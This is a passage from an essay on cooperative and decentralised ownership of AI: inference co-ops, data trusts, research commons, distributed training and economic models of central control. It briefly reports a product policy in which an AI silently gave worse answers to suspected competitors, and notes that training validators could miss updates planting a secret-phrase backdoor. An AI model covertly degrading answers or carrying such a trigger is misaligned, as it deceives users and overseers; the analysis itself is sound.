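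Verdegem doubts that breaking up the companies would help. People value a social network because everyone else is on it, so splitting it would make it much less useful. Collective ownership would change who controls the network while keeping it whole. This argument is good for social networks but weaker for language models, because a chatbot answers equally well whether or not a person's friends use it.

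Verdegem proposes commons for data, compute and skilled people in place of enclosure. Trusts would look after shared data, governments would pool money for computing centres, and better-funded universities would keep researchers who now leave for industry. Much of this is public spending, and Verdegem treats public and collective ownership as closely related. The two can diverge, however, because a national computing centre is accountable to ministers and a cooperative to its members.

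The platform cooperative movement, which the scholar and organiser Trebor Scholz helped to start, favours ownership by members. A platform cooperative is an online service owned by its users or workers, such as Stocksy, a stock photography agency that belongs partly to its photographers. Suppose a service costs $10 a month per user to run and charges $15. Outside shareholders gain if the manager raises the price to $18 and few users leave. If the users are the owners, they pay the extra $3 themselves and get it back as a refund or a better service, so they have little reason to charge it. Members also have little reason to make leaving difficult, though a manager who wants a larger organisation may still be tempted to do so.

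Scholz and Mark Esposito apply the idea to AI in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They call today's industry an "extraction stack", in which a few companies control everything from hardware to applications, and they want a "solidarity stack" with community-owned alternatives at each layer. Hostsharing, a German cooperative, already pools its members' money for shared servers. In Kenya, content moderators, data labellers and engineers have formed the Gamayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative to explore whether they can build local AI models in a company they own.

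Scholz and Esposito count 1.2 million workers in 53 countries, but that figure covers the cooperative digital economy in general rather than AI specifically. They describe the computing projects as experimental and modest. The International Cooperative Alliance represents about a billion people, but its role is to speak for cooperatives, not to run servers for them. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici also concede that cooperatives struggle to grow and find it very hard to finance themselves.

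Nathan Schneider, who studies online governance at the University of Colorado Boulder, puts part of the blame on how online communities are run. In an interview with Griffin, in *Airbnb, Uber, & Meetup wanted better exit options*, he remarks that his mother's garden club has more elections, bylaws and procedures than almost any online space he has joined. He calls the habit of running communities without them "implicit feudalism" and says it began before companies took over the internet, when people called online communities democratic but never built tools for making decisions together. If he is right, transferring ownership to users will achieve little unless somebody also writes the voting rules and people use them.

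### Why start with inference

Schneider and Scholz are allies, but they disagree about where to begin. Scholz and Esposito argue that communities must reclaim the infrastructure layer by layer, because a democratic AI cannot simply run on space rented from the companies it is meant to counter. Schneider instead rents space from such companies.

Schneider (2026) explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* that Metagov, a research network he co-leads, looked for points at which people could make AI more democratic. Inference stood out because its cost rises in proportion to use. A developer has to pay for a whole training run before it has any customers, while a group that buys inference pays only for the requests its members make. The group can therefore start small and let its income and costs grow together. It can also use open-weight models, so it doesn't need to develop its own.

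Large providers have an advantage, as Schneider acknowledges, because a busy data centre handles each request more cheaply than a quiet one. But a cooperative that buys from a busy data centre gets some of that saving through a lower price.

### How the Inference Cooperative works

Schneider registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026. He built the service from existing open-source programs with the help of an AI agent running on open-weight models, and had a basic chat service working within a day or two. Friends and students tested it first. Since then, members have reported faults, contributed code and made their own applications on it.

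The co-op passes requests to Swiss and other European suppliers, which run open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It owns neither the models nor the main computers. Members can choose a supplier that fits their priorities. One option runs models in encrypted enclaves, sealed areas of a computer whose contents even the operator cannot read. Another uses only renewable power, and a third offers models developed by public institutions. Programmers can connect their own software through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, which also makes it fairly easy to switch that software to another service.

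Members of the Inference Cooperative choose their own dues, starting at $5 a month. The cooperative says many pay $15. Every member receives a $15 monthly allowance and a vote, whatever they pay. Members who need more can buy credits, which never expire.

Schneider's first charter gave him all the power but required a change once the co-op had 50 members, which took about a month. The members then agreed to a second charter, under which they can adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. On 25 November they approved a group to look for computing suppliers that better fit their values and to maintain any hardware the co-op comes to own. The Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group* sets out the group's terms, which require the members' approval for every change of computing infrastructure.

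The co-op has no separate legal body. Its fiscal sponsor is Metagov, a nonprofit. A fiscal sponsor typically holds a project's money and signs its contracts. Schneider discloses in *An ant on sticks* that he sits on Metagov's board, so members could dismiss him as manager and he would still be on the board of the organisation that holds their legal identity. This may never matter in a friendly group of this size, but it would in a serious dispute.

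### Whether the dues cover the use

The dues do not cover the allowance if everyone uses all of it. Suppose half the members pay $5 and half pay $15, and each dollar of allowance costs the co-op a dollar. The average member pays $10 and may use $15. Dues cover this use only if members use, on average, no more than two thirds of the allowance, and the co-op has other costs as well. The table shows how this limit changes with the mix of members.

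| Members paying $15 (the rest pay $5) | Average dues | Highest affordable use of the allowance | The same, if overheads take a tenth of dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $7.50 | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | $10.00 | 67% | 60% |
| 75% | $12.50 | 83% | 75% |

Early members joined partly out of conviction, and many of them probably use little. The danger is that people who join later for the price will free-ride. A programmer who pays $5 and uses the full $15 allowance gets inference at a third of its cost. If 60 members use an average of $8 each a month, and half pay $5 while half pay $15, they pay $600 and cost $480, leaving a surplus of $120. Twelve newcomers who each pay $5 and use $15 would eliminate that surplus.

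The members could fix this by tying the allowance to the dues, though poorer members would then get less. They could also cut everyone's allowance to $10, or keep the present scheme for people who show they need it. Credits help because they make heavy users pay for what they use, but since credits never expire, the co-op must hold money in reserve to cover them. The Inference Cooperative already tells prospective members that its dues scale will need to change as usage grows, and that they will decide how. That decision will test its self-government more than anything it has faced so far, because some members will have to vote to pay more.

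### Donated computers and university members

The Public AI Inference Utility began a year earlier and relies on donors. It gives the public free access to models from public institutions, starting with Apertus from Switzerland and SEA-LION from Singapore. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national supercomputing centres can train such models but are not equipped to answer the public's questions around the clock. The utility sends each question to one of several clusters that governments and companies have lent it. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users in its first week.

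Amazon's cloud business was one of the lenders. In *Behind the scenes* (2026), Public AI describes a plan to serve about 2,500 simultaneous users from three servers in Zurich with eight chips each, using about $124,000 in computing credits over three months. That is about $16.50 a month per simultaneous user, and far less per registered user, since most are not using the service at any given moment. The credits lasted much longer than expected, and the utility later moved smaller models to cheaper Intel processors, also on Amazon's cloud.

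These figures support Schneider's view that inference is affordable, at least for models of this size (the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters). But one of the Zurich servers costs nearly $13,800 a month at the planned rate, whether or not anyone uses it. Covering that would take all the dues of almost 1,400 members paying an average of $10 a month. A small cooperative should therefore buy inference by the request and reserve machines only when it can keep them busy.

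In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Schneider proposes that universities jointly own an AI service. Many universities have signed contracts with AI companies, and Schneider complains that his own did so with almost no consultation. Member universities would elect the cooperative's board, which would include representatives chosen by students. The cooperative would run the large-scale service and manage legal liability, and each campus would set its own policies. A campus could, for example, have the models teach students step by step instead of writing their essays.

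| | Inference Cooperative | Public AI Inference Utility | Proposed university cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Individual members | Its own team, which publishes how it chooses models and spends money | A board that universities elect, with student seats |
| Who pays | Members | Lenders of computers, advertisers and charitable funders, with state support hoped for | Universities, at cost |
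| Whose computers | Commercial suppliers' | Those of governments and companies | Rented at first, perhaps its own later |

Universities would provide steadier funding than individuals, who can cancel at any time, and enough users to justify reserved machines. Schneider says the service could cost no more per user than recent university contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, but he had AI tools produce the financial models and says he cannot fully stand behind them. Universities could also face expensive liability if a student came to harm after a conversation with a model, because they would own the service. Schneider suggests that members might have to approve each use in advance, which would make the service safer but much less convenient than an ordinary chatbot.

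The Public AI team also has Metagov as its fiscal sponsor, and Public AI lists Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. Schneider, who advised its founders, calls the utility a consumer co-op, but it looks more like a charity because it offers free public access and uses donated computers. Its users have less influence over it than paying members would, because they cannot withdraw its funding.

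### Using members' own machines

Members could also avoid cloud companies by running one another's AI requests on computers they already own. co/core does this, although its makers, Graze, call it an experiment and warn people not to trust it with confidential work. In July 2026 Doug Belshaw and Tom Watson, who run a small "action lab", planned to try co/core with a group, but they switched to SwarmLLM, which runs a single model across several computers, because they wanted something smaller and easier for people to experience together (Belshaw and Watson, 2026, *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*). They still think exchange between members is worth testing.

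Price may be a greater obstacle than software. Darkbloom, a commercial network, pays people to run AI on idle Macs. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* puts the median earnings of its top 50 operators at about $160 a month. But the price of Anthropic's tokens (the units of text providers charge for) fell by 77% between May and October 2026, and an equal fall in earnings would cut that median to about $37. A researcher at the company behind the network said data centres had become efficient enough to cut prices by 90% and still make a profit.

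Falling prices hurt cooperatives that own machines and help those that rent, which favours Schneider's approach over Scholz's for now. The main argument for owning machines is that it protects a cooperative from a supplier that raises prices or refuses service. A cooperative can get much of that protection by using open-weight models that several suppliers offer, as the Inference Cooperative does. Members' own machines are still useful for privacy and as a reserve, even if they are a poor way to compete on price.

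### Data cooperatives and data trusts

People can also pool the data that others use to build AI. In a data cooperative, members contribute their data, vote on who may use it and share any income. In a data trust, a trustee makes these decisions for them. Garrido-Merchán notes that members' influence in a trust depends on whether they can instruct the trustee or can only leave. In the original proposal for such trusts, from 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence relied partly on members' ability to leave. They imagined many trusts with different terms, so people could move to one that suited them.

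Brookings' *Data co-ops* lists several attempts at data cooperatives. MIDATA in Switzerland and Salus Coop pool health records. MIDATA's patients can see their own records and decide whether medical researchers may use them. Driver's Seat gathered work records from gig drivers' phones, Swash collects web-browsing data, and Resonate brings together musicians, labels and fans.

Health records and drivers' earnings suit this arrangement because they are valuable in bulk and hard to get elsewhere. Collective decisions also make sense where one person's data reveals something about others, as a DNA test does about the test-taker's siblings. Co-op News' *As the tech revolution accelerates, Project Liberty calls for mutualised data* reports a similar argument based on collective consent.

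Dividing a data cooperative's income among its members is difficult. Suppose a cooperative holds 1,000 patients' records, 100 of them from people with a rare disease. A drug company offers $30,000 for the whole collection but would pay $20,000 for the 100 rare records alone. Equal shares give each patient $30, but the rare-disease patients could leave, sell their records together and get $200 each. To keep them, the cooperative must pay them at least $20,000, which leaves at most about $11 for each of the other 900. Some of those patients may withdraw because they think $11 is too little for their medical history. The World Economic Forum's *The key to designing sustainable data cooperatives* (2022) describes both dangers, and finds that paying members in proportion to the data they contribute does not always work, partly because some people are more reluctant to share than others.

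The payments are also small. According to an LSE article, one person's data is worth far less than pooled data, so a cooperative has to make many separate payments, and ordinary transaction fees can consume them. A cooperative could avoid this by spending the income on something that benefits its members as a group, such as research into a disease they share.

The evidence that data cooperatives work is thin. Scholz and Esposito cite MIDATA as proof that members will share good data willingly, but they give no figures for its membership, its revenue or the research it has supported. The Project Liberty Institute and Decentralization Research Center's *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (2025) draws on interviews and on a workshop with more than 38 cooperative leaders and experts, who know the field well but mostly want it to succeed. READ-COOP, which runs the AI service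 Transkribus for reading historical handwriting, is more established. It started with a large grant from the European Commission, according to Hypha's *The Other AI*. Hypha, itself a technology cooperative, left a 2025 conference on cooperative AI wanting more working examples and fewer academic discussions.

### A research commons

The cooperatives described so far mostly use or supply AI that others develop. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wants a shared institution that can do frontier research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, but objects to the conclusion that a few companies should therefore decide who may work on it.

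Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He thinks the people who run the leading laboratories are mostly thoughtful, but that good intentions cannot replace a system of government.

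Konwinski also argues that openness makes technology safer. Aviation and medicine improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only employees of a few laboratories can study the strongest systems, fewer people will find their faults, and those who do will work for the companies responsible. The proposed commons would give researchers from many institutions large amounts of compute and access to leading models, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies.

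Konwinski uses the internet as a precedent, because its designers kept its basic rules open when telecommunications firms had strong incentives to close them. The comparison fits published research and model parameters, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, but it fits compute badly. If a commons has 10,000 chips and 50 research teams each want 1,000 of them, 40 teams must wait, and somebody has to choose which. Konwinski says much more about the resources the commons needs than about who would make such choices. Without rules for allocating chips, the commons' largest funders would probably decide.

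Training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons will not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes that limited resources will lead its researchers to designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook. That could happen, but it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Independent testing is a more dependable benefit, because outsiders with access to a model can find a flaw in it for much less than it costs to train one.

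### When a commons holds only one layer

Open research can still strengthen the companies it is meant to check, since they are often best placed to use its results. Garrido-Merchán treats this as a general weakness of shared institutions. His taxonomy, published in June 2026, divides AI into five layers: data, compute, models, knowledge (such as shared tests and software) and energy. For each layer, he asks how well an institution performs eight tasks drawn from Ostrom's principles. One of the resulting 40 cells covers penalties for members who take more than their share of compute.

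Garrido-Merchán's main claim is that a commons holding only one layer can be enclosed again at another. For example, a group of hospitals might jointly train a diagnostic model while each keeps its own patients' records. If the company that coordinates the training keeps the finished model, it can charge the hospitals to use it, however carefully they governed their data. He argues that lasting institutions will combine layers, so that a data cooperative might work with a shared computing centre and an open model project, each supplying what the others lack. He regards BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as a good example. An open collaboration of researchers built it on a publicly funded supercomputer and released the parameters, and others measured the carbon emissions from its training.

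Garrido-Merchán also scores how mature existing institutions are in each of the 40 cells. He rates data institutions as the most evenly developed, and energy and graduated penalties as the weakest areas. He calls the scores "a map, not a measurement", and they are his own judgement from reading the literature.

The claim about which institutions last also calls for caution. The taxonomy's examples of data trusts and data cooperatives are papers that proposed them, so they aren't evidence that such institutions endure. BLOOM shows that a collaboration can build and release a model, but not that it can maintain a competitive one for years. Re-enclosure is still a real danger, as the hospital example shows, and a group can guard against it by settling who will own the results before it contributes anything.

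Free-riding on an open model means using it without helping to maintain it. Garrido-Merchán observes that the richest users tend to benefit most and contribute least. Share-alike licences try to correct this by requiring people who improve a shared resource to share their improvements. These licences are hard to enforce against a company that uses a model privately, and if a licence drives away commercial users, the project may lose their contributions too. A cooperative that sells a service has a simpler remedy, since it can stop serving people who do not pay.

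Owning every layer would require the capital that Schneider sought to avoid by choosing inference, and it may be unnecessary. If twenty companies can run the same open-weight model, a cooperative that rents from one of them can move to another, so no single supplier can enclose its work. Good self-governance would not give a cooperative that protection if only one company could run its model. The number of independent suppliers at the layers a cooperative does not own may therefore matter more than how many layers it owns. By that standard, the Inference Cooperative is fairly safe from any one hosting company, but its members could do little about a shortage of advanced chips, which would raise prices at all of its suppliers.

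## The case for training models on computers with many owners

The Inference Cooperative can switch hosting companies, but it relies on other organisations to pay for training the models it runs. Decentralised training would share that cost by training one model on computers in many places, with different owners, linked by ordinary internet connections. If enough people each supplied a few chips, no single company would need to own the training cluster.

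Jake Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026) makes the boldest version of this claim. Brukhman invests in such networks, so the article is advocacy. He compares today's data centres to the mainframes that personal computers displaced, and argues that nobody could outspend, sanction or seize a network of millions of privately owned machines. In a more modest opinion piece in Observer (September 2026), someone who works on distributed training expects the largest sites to survive, but thinks universities, regional operators and independent owners could also sell compute for serious training runs. Both arguments depend on chips being able to train a model together over connections far slower than those inside a data centre.

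### Why training usually needs one site

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, each group of chips processes some text and calculates how to adjust the parameters to predict that text slightly better. The groups then average their adjustments, which keeps every copy of the model identical, and move on to the next batch. The chips may exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

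If the model has 72 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, a full set of adjustments is 144 gigabytes. One fast data-centre link, at 50 gigabytes a second, can send that in about three seconds, and servers use several links at once. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second would take 3.2 hours. Over a run of 100,000 steps, each contributor would spend more than 36 years sending adjustments.

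Ordinary training also stops when one machine fails, because all the others are waiting for it. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to show how fragile even a well-run cluster is. Volunteers' computers drop out much more often.

### Exchanging updates less often

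Most decentralised training builds on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed for groups of chips with poor connections between them. It works in rounds:

1. Each site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for about 500 steps, and the copies drift apart.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the round began.
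4. The sites send these changes and average them.
5. An outer update applies the average to the shared model. It includes momentum, so a parameter that has moved the same way in recent rounds goes a little further.
6. Every site downloads the new shared model and starts again.

If a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and three sites move it to 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06, the average change is 0.04. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.04, and momentum from earlier increases might take it to 1.05.

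Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, while ordinary training with the same compute and data scored 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, so the tests could not show whether DiLoCo would work at the scale of a useful chatbot.

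### Sending less and storing less

Contributors can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo, a method used by Templar, a network run by the company Covenant AI. A contributor sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to two bits. It records what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's changes, so small changes in a consistent direction are eventually sent. This reduces each upload for a 72-billion-parameter model to about 2 gigabytes.

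| Method | Size of each upload | How often | Total upload time for 100,000 steps at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 144 GB | Every step | 36 years |
| DiLoCo | 144 GB | Every 500 steps | 27 days |
| SparseLoCo, with Templar's settings | 2 GB | Every 30 steps | 6 days |

Downloads are a bigger burden, because each contributor needs everyone else's changes. With 17 contributors, that is over 30 gigabytes a round, which would take about 42 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. That implies download speeds of about 3.6 gigabits a second, seven times the limit given in the paper, which may have been meant in megabytes rather than megabits. Templar's contributors evidently had much faster connections than most homes.

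They also needed enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, another company, removes this requirement by splitting the model into stages, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. The results for a passage of 4,096 tokens would normally come to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed its model so that the results are about a hundredth of that size. Avraham and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, calculate that the method suits larger models even better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

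### What the networks have trained

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI (Templar) | Pluralis Research |
| Date | 2024 | Paper published March 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Contributors at one time | Up to 14 | 17 on average | About 60, plus 44 company machines |
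| Typical contribution | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | At least 8 Nvidia B200 chips | One consumer or workstation graphics card |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware, when a place was free |

INTELLECT-1 showed that a DiLoCo-style run could train a model with billions of parameters, though the model was weak. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, it scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B scored 42%. Prime Intellect then used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for training INTELLECT-2. Scattered computers suit this work because they can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. But the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

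Covenant-72B is much stronger. Lidin and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on two of seven tests, including MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on the other five. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, and training continued as they came and went.

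But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, 32 months before the Covenant paper. A close match with it shows that the method can produce a working model of this size, but provides little evidence of how Covenant-72B compares with current models. The comparison also can't show how much the method reduces quality, because the two models were trained on different text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled.

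The Pluralis run had a better control. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on the same text in a conventional cluster for 27,000 of the main run's 60,000 steps, and its prediction error was only slightly lower. This comparison isolates the effect of unreliable, scattered machines, but it does not measure any harm from the compression, because both models used the same compressed design. The Pluralis network also processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100s, which is respectable for mostly consumer hardware.

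The paper on Pluralis's training run reports 330 contributing machines over 40 days, with about 60 connected at any time. Pluralis also ran 44 of its own machines in a data centre. The 24 that handled the first and last stages supplied 30% of the computing capacity. If the other 20 were equally powerful, the company supplied about 56%. Brukhman, however, writes that the run used thousands of graphics processors and took place entirely outside corporate data centres.

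### The distance from the frontier

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, roughly two for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct the parameters. By this estimate, training Covenant-72B took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The same formula gives 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1 and 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B.

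In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. This implies that Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also found that the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, a frontier run now uses several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

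Decentralised runs had been growing faster, at about 20 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculated that if both trends continued, they would meet in five and a half years, in 2031. Brukhman cites this difference in growth rates and concludes that only the date is in doubt. Epoch AI itself concluded that decentralised training probably won't catch up this decade. It estimated that the networks could find enough computers to keep growing this fast for three to six years. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B used more than 6 × 10²³ operations, the top of the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs.

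Bandwidth is probably no longer the main obstacle to decentralized training. Pluralis argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that no core technical barrier remains, and Epoch AI broadly agrees, though it expects some loss of efficiency. Going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single cluster to match its results.

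Finding enough chips is harder. At the average rate per machine in the Pluralis run, matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take nearly 700,000 machines, assuming no loss of efficiency. Epoch AI looked for precedents in other networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak speed, about as many as GPT-4's training used. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

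The task is harder than these precedents suggest. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of a problem without constantly combining their results. Bitcoin pays people to contribute equipment, and a training network would also have to pay, in competition with AI companies that rent the same chips. Enthusiasts may accept less than the market rent, and Pluralis had more of them than it could use. Judging by internet addresses, 612 people applied to contribute, and two thirds never got in. But a frontier run would need about a thousand times as many contributors.

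A network could still be useful if its models were well below the frontier. Brukhman expects specialised models for fields such as biology and materials science to need far less compute, and Epoch AI thinks networks could produce larger open models that trail the best closed ones. But governments can monitor a few huge data centres much more easily than thousands of small sites, so a network that no company controls may also escape safety rules.

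### Checking the contributors' work

A network that anyone can join needs to detect people who send useless updates or sabotage the model. Templar uses a program called a validator, which tests a sample of the updates in each round. It measures the model's prediction error on a little text, applies one contributor's update and measures the error again. If the error falls, the contributor's score rises. The scores carry over between rounds, as chess ratings do between games, so one lucky result has little effect.

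Someone could cheat by copying another contributor's update. To catch this, Templar assigns each contributor particular text to train on and checks whether the update helps more with that text than with other text. If an update cuts the error by 0.010 on the assigned text and by 0.006 on other text, for example, the contributor probably did the work. If the figures are reversed, the contributor probably copied the update and receives a negative score. The network also rescales the updates so that no one can dominate the average by sending enormous changes. On average, 24 contributors submitted updates each round, and the network used 17 of them.

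These checks should catch laziness and crude sabotage. They are less likely to catch an update that improves ordinary predictions but teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, because the validator's sample of text is unlikely to include that phrase. Open participation could therefore let contributors plant the hidden loyalties that Hadshar fears from developers.

Pluralis puts more of its effort into controlling how machines join. Its central server checks each machine's memory and connection, verifies that its software is unmodified and issues a temporary pass. The new machine then spends 400 steps updating its copy of the model and another 100 doing trial work on real text before its results count. Any machine that fails two out of three averaging rounds removes itself. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that learning slowed markedly when fewer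 than about 85% of the machines completed each round. In the main run, many contributors left at once near step 40,000, and the model recovered without intervention.

### Payment and the right to use the model

Templar paid contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues its own digital token, TAO. Rewards depended entirely on analysis of the updates contributors sent, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). A contributor's income therefore varied with both TAO's price and the quality of the work. Covenant AI released the finished model under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it without paying a fee.

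That makes Covenant-72B an open-access resource and leaves a gap in Brukhman's economic argument. Brukhman points out that open models cost a great deal to build and almost nothing to copy, and proposes to solve this by paying the people who supply the computing. But if anyone can copy the model, its users have little reason to pay, so the network depends on people buying its tokens to fund those payments. A network that charges for access can pay its contributors from sales, but its model is then no longer open in the usual sense.

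Pluralis has chosen the second course and wants to divide a model among its contributors so that none of them can take all of it. The network could then sell access and share the income. This arrangement resembles a cooperative more closely than Templar does, because the people who built the model could keep out those who do not pay. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds all the parameters. In the 2026 run, however, Pluralis had its own machines at every stage and saved regular copies of their contents, so it could presumably have assembled the complete model.

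### Who makes the decisions

One company can control a training run even when the hardware is spread across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that train a model across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the corporate version with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, all of which one developer could own. Methods like DiLoCo may help the largest companies get around local limits on electricity while leaving them just as powerful.

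Even when the computers have many owners, someone has to choose the model's design, its training text and the rules for joining. Pluralis made these choices for its run. It can also expel contributors by declining to renew their machine's pass, and only its own machines average the updates. Avraham and colleagues state that "this run was not decentralized", although they hope later versions will need no central organiser.

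Templar's contributors were more independent of one another, but they relied on Bittensor, a network that advertised itself as having no owner even though a three-person group approved its upgrades. In April 2026, a month after the Covenant paper, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling that group and of cutting off Covenant's token payments. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the accusations and a 15% fall in the price of Bittensor's token, TAO, within two hours. Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

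The two projects differ in how well they could withstand losing their largest participant. Without Pluralis, its network would lose the first and last stages of the model and every machine that averages updates, so training would stop. Templar could replace any one of its contributors, and people can keep using Covenant-72B whatever happens to Covenant AI or Bittensor. Training a successor without them would be harder, because the chip owners would first have to agree on what to build, who would score their work and how to pay for it.

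## The argument that AI favours central control

A company that owns all its chips can quickly decide matters that independent chip owners would have to negotiate. Economists have long recognised this advantage of central control, but also that the people at the centre know too little. If AI removes that drawback, even shared institutions that their members run well could lose to central ones.

### Hayek on local knowledge

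In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied that no board could have that information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a committee of experts might gather most scientific knowledge. But other useful facts are scattered among individuals, such as who has an idle machine or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change daily and are lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

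That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices could supply. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

Hayek argued against government planners, but his reasoning applies equally to the headquarters of a large company. It also supports most proposals for dispersed control of AI, including Krier's personal agents, which are useful largely because they have information about their users' circumstances.

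### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* what follows if AI can gather local knowledge after all. Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as the managers of two cafés and the company behind them. Each café can belong to its manager or to headquarters. All three parties can invest effort that no contract can specify. For example, a contract can require a manager to open at seven, but not to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three agree on who will own what, then invest, and then divide the income.

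The division depends on what each party could earn without the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount its arrival would add if the parties entered a room in random order. A manager arrives last in a third of the possible orders, finds only headquarters there in a sixth, and arrives before headquarters in the remaining half. In that half, the manager receives what the café can earn alone if they own it, and nothing otherwise.

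All three invest too little because each receives only part of what their effort creates. Total income is therefore higher when the owners are those with stronger reasons to invest.

If nobody can transfer local knowledge, local ownership always yields more than central ownership, which is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. If headquarters owns a café's building, it gains no extra reason to invest, because it still cannot run the café without the manager's knowledge. The manager also loses the fallback of running the café alone.

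AI may make the knowledge transferable. A shopkeeper once remembered which customers liked peppermint ice cream, and Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from till records. Two numbers then matter. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable an investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of an investment's value that a manager can achieve without headquarters. Central ownership yields more whenever

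λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when the manager and headquarters work with that café, and $12 when the manager works alone, so that α is 0.2. A manager who owns the café gets a sixth of the $60 and half of the $12, or $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager loses the share of the $12 but gets a sixth of $60 × λ, or $10 × λ. Under either arrangement, the manager also gets a third of what the hour adds when all three work together. Once λ exceeds 1.6, even the managers have more reason to work hard under central ownership. Headquarters also has more reason to invest, so total income rises.

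### What changes with ten cafés

Headquarters can only pay attention to so much. If there are N managers and headquarters can process K of their cafés, central ownership yields more whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the part in brackets is about 1.24. The threshold then depends on the number of cafés that headquarters can process.

| Cafés headquarters can process | Coordination gain above which central ownership yields more |
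|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

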